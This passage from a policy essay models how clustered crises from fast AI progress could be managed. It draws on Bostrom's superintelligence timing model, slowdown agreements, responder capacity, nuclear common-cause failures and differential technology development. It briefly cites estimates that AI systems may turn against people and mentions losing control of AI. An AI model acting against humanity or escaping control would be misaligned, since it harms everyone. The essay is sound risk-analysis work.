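Waiting may be better than either choice, because safety research can reduce the danger. Bostrom assumes that everyone has a constant yearly risk of death before the launch, m₀, and a lower one after a successful launch, m₁. The chance of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r. The best time to wait is

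t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. The table gives some of his results.

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Starting risk of 5% | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% | Starting risk of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
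| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Waits are longest when the starting risk is high and research reduces it moderately or slowly. In the model, waiting ends when the safety gained from another year no longer outweighs the deaths during that year. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, this happens when the chance of catastrophe is still about 19%.

These numbers can favor a long delay. Kokotajlo estimates that even under Plan A, which delays superintelligence by ten years, the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15%. In Bostrom's basic model, a ten-year delay that reduced the risk to 15% would raise life expectancy if the risk of launching now were above 33%. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions, so the delay could be worthwhile even for someone who cares only about living longer. Better medicines during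 those ten years would strengthen the case for delay.

Bostrom also models a case in which safety research speeds up once researchers have a nearly finished system to study. The best plan is then often, in his phrase, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before using it widely.

That advice could make a crisis cluster worse. Moving quickly until the last stage would bring the earlier challenges closer together, and the late pause wouldn't separate them. Bostrom's model includes one catastrophic decision and no series of challenges before it. He recognises that nearly superintelligent systems might make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people build biological weapons, and he models this as a higher death rate. But that rate doesn't depend on how fast developers reached that point.

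Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, criticises both Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and Amodei's essay for defending faster AI development, a position he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. LessWrong readers of Bostrom's paper object mainly that it leaves out future generations. One points out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on a small chance of immortality. Another says that people alive today care about their children's happiness and don't want the world to end, and that life expectancy measures neither concern.

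Including future generations makes the best wait much longer. When the starting risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait in the table is 9.4 years. If the survival of future generations counts for as much as the extended lives of everyone alive today, the wait becomes about 17 years, and if it counts for ten times as much, about 39 years. These figures ignore the chance that something else destroys humanity in the meantime.

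Bostrom replies that he examined one part of a complicated moral question and doesn't endorse this view as the whole answer. He also says that the models don't support any particular policy by themselves.

### Crises that AI doesn't drive

Natural pandemics and volcanic eruptions would continue during an AI slowdown, and people would have less help from AI in dealing with them. Suppose a severe pandemic has a 2% chance of starting each year, and advanced AI would halve that chance by helping scientists detect and stop outbreaks. The chance of at least one severe pandemic over the next 15 years is about 18% if this AI arrives in five years and 26% if it arrives only at the end. The delay therefore adds about eight percentage points to a risk that would mostly exist anyway.

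Climate change can also get worse during an AI slowdown, because carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere. If AI would make clean energy much cheaper, delaying it would keep temperatures higher for a long time. But a slowdown could also reduce emissions if fast AI development would have required huge numbers of data centres and factories running on fossil fuels.

Astral Codex Ten argues that as a delay continues, the danger from AI falls while other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, grow, until further delay does more harm than good. According to the article, this would probably take decades rather than centuries, so the argument counts more against a permanent ban than against a slowdown of several years.

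Slower AI progress could also leave governments better able to handle other crises. In the queue of five challenges, halving the growth rate gives decision-makers about two and a half months free after each of the first four. If a pandemic began in one of those breaks, they could at first respond to it without also having to handle an AI challenge.

### Relying on one lever

Slowing a driver shared by several challenges makes them all depend on the slowdown, so they all become more dangerous if it ends. Suppose each of five challenges has a 40% chance of going badly without protection and a 10% chance with it, and any protection has a 30% chance of failing. On average, about one challenge goes badly whether a single agreement covers all five or each has its own safeguard that fails independently. The chance that three or more go badly is 10% with the single agreement and 5% with separate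 safeguards, but the single agreement also gives a better chance that none goes badly, 44% compared with 35%.

An agreement would also have to last. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. An agreement with even a 5% chance of collapse each year has a 40% chance of collapsing within ten years, which could be too high a risk if the overhang is large.

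The power to enforce a slowdown can cause harm even if the agreement holds. Bostrom warns that governments could become more totalitarian as they build the means to enforce it, or could exempt military projects, which would move AI development out of public view. A temporary pause could also become permanent and deprive people of AI's benefits.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that tracking chips is not comparable to an "Orwellian dystopia". Under Plan A, inspectors would mostly watch a few companies and very large data centres, and people could still talk to AI systems in private. The plan also has no single world regulator, and developers would have to publish their research, including the values they gave their models. These rules would make abuse harder to hide. But governments might need more intrusive rules later, when people could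 train dangerous AI on ordinary equipment.

Limits that governments raise in steps would reduce the harm if an agreement to slow AI collapsed. If capability would otherwise double every 3.6 months, a two-year freeze postpones between six and seven doublings. A limit that lets capability grow at half its usual rate postpones half as many, so there would be less progress to catch up on if the agreement ended. Governments would also find it easier to loosen or tighten such a limit than to negotiate a new one.

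Bostrom thinks the United States and China might manage a less ambitious arrangement, in which both suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle. A series of pauses could stagger the challenges, whereas a single early pause would only postpone them. In the queue of five challenges, a pause of about five months after each of the first four would mean that none had to wait, provided that little progress built up during the pauses. If the third pause failed, the decision-makers would still have benefited from the first two.

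## Measures that help without slowing the driver

The crises in any cluster compete for the same responders, so governments can reduce the harm from all of them at once by improving those responders. This works even when the crises coincide by chance and there is no driver to slow.

### Better responders

In the ten-crisis example, responders could handle three crises a year. If they expand to handle four, overloaded years fall from 1.3% to 0.2% when the crises are independent, and from 12.4% to 7.3% when they share a driver. The extra capacity prevents more than four times as many overloaded years when the crises share a driver, but it nearly ends overload only when they are independent.

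Responders can also work faster. In the queue of five challenges, each takes 12 months to handle and a new one arrives every 7.2 months. Cutting a month from the handling time saves as much waiting as adding a month to every gap. If each challenge took only seven months, none would wait, and the decision-makers would finish the last one in month 36. A slowdown that widened the gaps to 12 months would also end the waiting, but they wouldn't finish until month 60. A second team working alongside the first would also end the waiting, even if neither team worked faster.

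MacAskill and Moorhouse favour improving decision-making because it helps with many challenges at once, including ones nobody has foreseen. Suppose ten challenges each have a 30% chance of going badly, and planners can foresee only six of them. If better decision-making cut each risk by a third, it would prevent one failure on average. Separate safeguards would have to cut the risk from each of the six foreseen challenges by more than half to do as well.

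Their suggestions include AI tools that check arguments and make forecasts, higher government salaries for technical experts, and support for competent, responsible leaders. They noted in 2025 that American and British civil servants in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the most powerful models available to the public. They also suggest agreeing in advance on an event that would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Without such a marker, each advance might seem too small to justify an emergency response.

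There is some evidence that AI can improve people's reasoning. In one experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted for a couple of months. But that experiment concerned individuals' beliefs, so it is only weak evidence that AI would help governments make better decisions in a crisis.

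Some delays will remain however good the advice is. American regulators met to consider emergency approval of Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse think one reason for the delay may have been a rule requiring 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Suppose each challenge takes 12 months, with eight spent on analysis, which AI makes ten times as fast, and four on consultations and votes, which it can't shorten. Each challenge then takes 4.8 months. The decision-makers can keep up if capability grows at its recent pace, but they fall behind if it doubles in less than 2.4 months. If it doubled every month, the waiting times for the five challenges would total 28 months.

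Better responders are therefore most useful when challenges arrive at a moderate pace, and a slowdown becomes more valuable as the pace increases. MacAskill and Moorhouse list slowing the intelligence explosion as a way to improve decision-making, since it gives people more time to think. But better responders also help with earthquakes and natural pandemics, and a government can improve its own responders without waiting for its rivals to agree. They can do little, however, about a disaster that does most of its damage before they can act.

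Some safeguards need no response time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the interval between important changes in AI capability with the time people need to assess each change and respond. It notes that a shorter interval doesn't prove safeguards inadequate, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour. A laboratory that checks every order for dangerous DNA, for example, doesn't need a new rule each time a better model appears.

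### Stopping one cause from reaching several systems

Nuclear engineers distinguish between the *root cause* of a failure and the *coupling factor* that lets the same cause affect several components. Suppose a maintenance manual gives the wrong setting for a valve, and one technician uses it to service all four of a reactor's pumps. The error is the root cause, and the shared manual and technician are the coupling factor. Correcting the manual would prevent the failures. Even if nobody has noticed the error, having different crews work from separately written manuals could confine it to one pump.

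Nine countries, which operate about 48% of the world's nuclear power units, pool their records of common-cause failures. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,197 events. In 173, every redundant component failed, and in another 267, at least two failed but not all. Human actions in design or operation, rather than manufacturing faults, were the main causes of the complete failures.

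Chatri and colleagues also describe a study of 142 events that suggested a poor safety culture. Mistakes by plant staff and inadequate procedures contributed to about 77% of them. Similar components usually have the same procedure, often carried out by the same people, so using different staff for different components can be an effective defence.

Engineers have three other common defences against coupling. One is separation, such as putting pumps in different rooms so that a fire or flood reaches only one. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly recommend spreading AI data centres and the most important parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. Their aim is to stop anyone from gaining too much power, but spreading them out would also limit the damage from a war or an earthquake in one country. It wouldn't help against a flaw in a model that all the data centres were running.

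*Diversity* of design addresses that kind of flaw. If one pump runs on electricity and another on steam, a power cut won't stop both. Digital controls can undo this protection. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, warns that shared software, networks and power supplies can make a plant's safety systems less diverse, separate and independent. In the international records, five of the ten events involving digital controls were complete failures, compared with 8% of all events, though ten cases are too few for a firm conclusion. Government departments that all relied on the same AI model for advice could likewise all make the same mistake at once.

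With *staggered testing*, engineers test similar components at different times. Suppose they test each of two pumps once a month, and a hidden fault disables both at a random moment. If they test both pumps on the same day, the fault goes unnoticed for an average of half a month. If they test the pumps two weeks apart and check the other whenever one fails its test, the average is a quarter of a month. With n pumps tested at even intervals, the average is 1/n of the same-day average. Staggering also gives engineers a chance to notice a maintenance error on one pump before they repeat it on the next.

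The closest equivalent for AI is to release a new system to a few users before making it widely available. Koh and Sanguanmoo support this caution in an extension of their model, in which people may find ways to make a dangerous technology safe, but their chance of doing so stays the same or falls as scale increases. So a small release may make a fault easier to fix, as well as exposing fewer people to it.

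Weaker coupling can greatly reduce overload even if the average number of crises stays the same. Suppose five of the ten crises in the shared-driver example stop depending on the driver, but each still has a 10% chance of happening in a year. The share of overloaded years would fall from 12.4% to 4.4%, with the average still at one crisis a year. A country could achieve something like this for its food supply by buying grain from a region with different rainfall. That region would have bad harvests too, but usually not in the years when the country's own reservoirs were low.

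### Acting on local drivers

Crises often have local causes as well as a global driver, and people may be able to act on the local ones. *Regime Shifts in the Anthropocene* (Rocha, Peterson and Biggs, 2015) examines this possibility in ecosystems. A *regime shift* is a large, lasting and often surprising change in an ecosystem, as when a clear lake turns murky or algae replace the coral on a reef.

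One study compared 25 types of regime shift using a database that summarises more than 800 scientific papers. It linked a driver to a shift if the literature suggested that the driver contributed, and found 57 drivers. The shifts had an average of 11.2 drivers each, ranging from 3 for the change from steppe to tundra to 22 for the loss of mangroves. Climate change contributed to 19 of the 25 shifts, agriculture to 17 and fishing to 15, while 14 drivers each contributed to only one.

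Rocha and colleagues tested whether certain drivers tend to contribute to the same types of shift. They compared the real network of drivers and shifts with 10,000 random networks in which each driver and each shift kept its original number of links. Drivers shared shifts far more than chance would explain. For example, climate change, agriculture, deforestation and erosion were among seven drivers, and every pair of the seven contributed to at least ten of the same shifts. The researchers conclude that continued global change will probably raise the risk of many shifts at the same time, but they did not measure whether the shifts actually happen together.

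Rocha and colleagues then classified each driver by the scale at which people would have to manage it. If several scales were possible, they chose the broadest at which action was likely to be strong enough to prevent the shift. People could manage 62% of the drivers locally or nationally, while 38% needed international action. A town can reduce the sewage that reaches a bay, for instance, even if it can't stop the sea from warming. They conclude that local and regional action can lower the risk of many shifts even without a rapid reduction in global drivers.

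People can manage some drivers locally, such as agriculture, deforestation and erosion. These contribute to many types of shift, so acting on them can protect several ecosystems at once. But the largest shifts, such as the melting of the Greenland ice sheet, depend almost entirely on greenhouse gases, climate and the oceans, so local managers can do little about them.

The 62% is a share of drivers, not of risk, because the study didn't estimate how much each driver contributes. One global driver could matter more than several local ones. Rocha and colleagues warn that unless people slow or reverse global change, it will eventually overwhelm local management. But they think halting climate change alone would not prevent most of the shifts.

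The threshold model helps explain why local protection may not last. If a local measure doubles the level of a driver that a system can withstand, the crisis comes one doubling time later. That delay is 20 years if the driver doubles every 20 years, but only 3.6 months if it doubles every 3.6 months, as AI capability has recently done by one metric. Halving the driver's growth rate would double the delay, so a slowdown makes this kind of local protection more valuable.

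### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Speeding up protective technologies or delaying dangerous ones can change the order in which they arrive, which a uniform slowdown does not. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs et al., 2022) recommends considering both. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), makes the same proposal under a new name.

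In the earlier example, AI made an attack possible about seven months before a defence, and a slowdown lengthened that dangerous period. If researchers instead bring the defence forward by eight months, there is no dangerous period. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people could gain a few months by collecting the right data in advance or building tools that use new AI capabilities as soon as they appear.

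Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes three kinds of protective technology. A safety technology changes the dangerous technology itself, as carbon capture does for coal power. A defensive technology reduces the harm without changing the source. For example, quantum computers may eventually break nearly all current encryption, so governments and companies are racing to introduce codes that can resist them. A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does in place of coal. For AI, Sandberg recommends speeding up research on safety relative to research on capabilities.

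Slowing all research could even weaken defences relative to threats, according to a model in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). In this model, large organisations use the latest science for defence, while the threat comes from small groups that are T years behind. If science advances at a rate g per year, and defensive and offensive uses take up shares s and o of the available capabilities, then

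Defence / offence = (s / o) × (1 + g)^T

Faster science increases this ratio because it puts large organisations further ahead. If small groups are ten years behind, slowing scientific progress from 3% a year to 1.5% lowers the ratio by about 14%. If AI gives small groups half the capabilities they would otherwise lack, the same slowdown lowers it by only about 6%. If AI closes the gap completely, the slowdown has no effect.

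This is a reason to be selective about what to slow, but it doesn't show that a slowdown would increase total harm. Slower science also gives small groups fewer dangerous capabilities at any given date. The model also leaves out the danger that people lose control of AI.

The main objection to changing the order of technologies is that the same capability can often both protect and harm. An AI system that finds flaws in software can help engineers repair them or help criminals exploit them. Sandberg accepts that the approach works less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict. Even experts can misjudge a technology. In the 1960s, Soviet officials let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish research on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers later used his research to develop stealth bombers.

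Sandberg replies that such judgements are unreliable but not always impossible. People could tell that a nuclear weapon would be more destructive than a conventional one before anyone had built one. When a technology spreads slowly, people can also learn from its early effects, as they did with cars before adding seat belts and airbags. He adds that people who disagree about whether a technology is good often agree about what would make it safer.

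For AI, this suggests paying attention to particular uses as well as general capabilities. If a new model can find software flaws, its developer could give it to the people who maintain important software a few months before releasing it to everyone else. The model would be just as capable, but they could start fixing flaws before others could use it. This would work less well if rivals released similar models or users were slow to install the repairs.

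Protective technology also needs less agreement than a ban, because one willing organisation can be enough to create a defence, whereas a ban can be defeated by any developer who refuses to comply. If ten organisations each have an independent 20% chance of funding a useful defence, there is an 89% chance that at least one will fund it. Likewise, if ten developers each have a 20% chance of building something dangerous, there is an 89% chance that at least one will build it.

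However, a defence may exist for years before people use it properly. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with locks to prevent unauthorised use. Sandberg notes that the armed forces resented the locks, took many years to introduce them fully, and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology to contain advanced AI, because the defences would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. Some future weapons may be much easier to build than to defend against. Even if defences against five kinds of weapon each had an independent 90% chance of being good enough, the chance that all five were would be only 59%. Defensive technology can still reduce the danger, even if it isn't enough by itself.

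### Comparing the points of action

We can use the ten-crisis example to compare acting on the driver, the coupling, a single crisis and the responders. As before, a year is overloaded if it has more crises than responders can handle. They can handle three unless their capacity increases.

| Point of action | Example | Common-cause cluster | Coincidental cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 crisis a year on average; 12.4% of years overloaded | 1 crisis a year on average; 1.3% of years overloaded |
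| Driver | Halve how often it is high | 0.625 crises; 6.2% overloaded | No shared driver to act on |
| Coupling | Make five of the crises independent of the driver | 1 crisis; 4.4% overloaded | The crises are already independent |
| Single crisis | Halve its risk | 0.95 crises; 11.4% overloaded | 0.95 crises; 1.1% overloaded |
| Responders | Increase their capacity from three crises to four | 1 crisis; 7.3% overloaded | 1 crisis; 0.2% overloaded |

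The examples may differ greatly in cost, so the table doesn't show which is the best use of money. The best choice also depends on what people want to reduce. Among these examples, weakening the coupling prevents the most overload in the common-cause cluster, but only acting on the driver or on a single crisis reduces the number of crises. If most of the harm comes from the crises themselves rather than from overload, acting on the driver has a large advantage.

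The measures can also be combined. In the common-cause cluster, halving how often the driver is high and increasing the responders' capacity to four would together reduce the share of overloaded years to 3.7%.

People often have to choose a response before they know whether a cluster of crises has a shared driver or arose by chance. If they think a shared driver is about 49% likely, acting on it would prevent as many overloaded years, on average, as expanding the responders' capacity. Below that probability, the extra capacity would prevent more. Extra capacity would be useful in either case, but if the driver is real, acting on it would also prevent crises.
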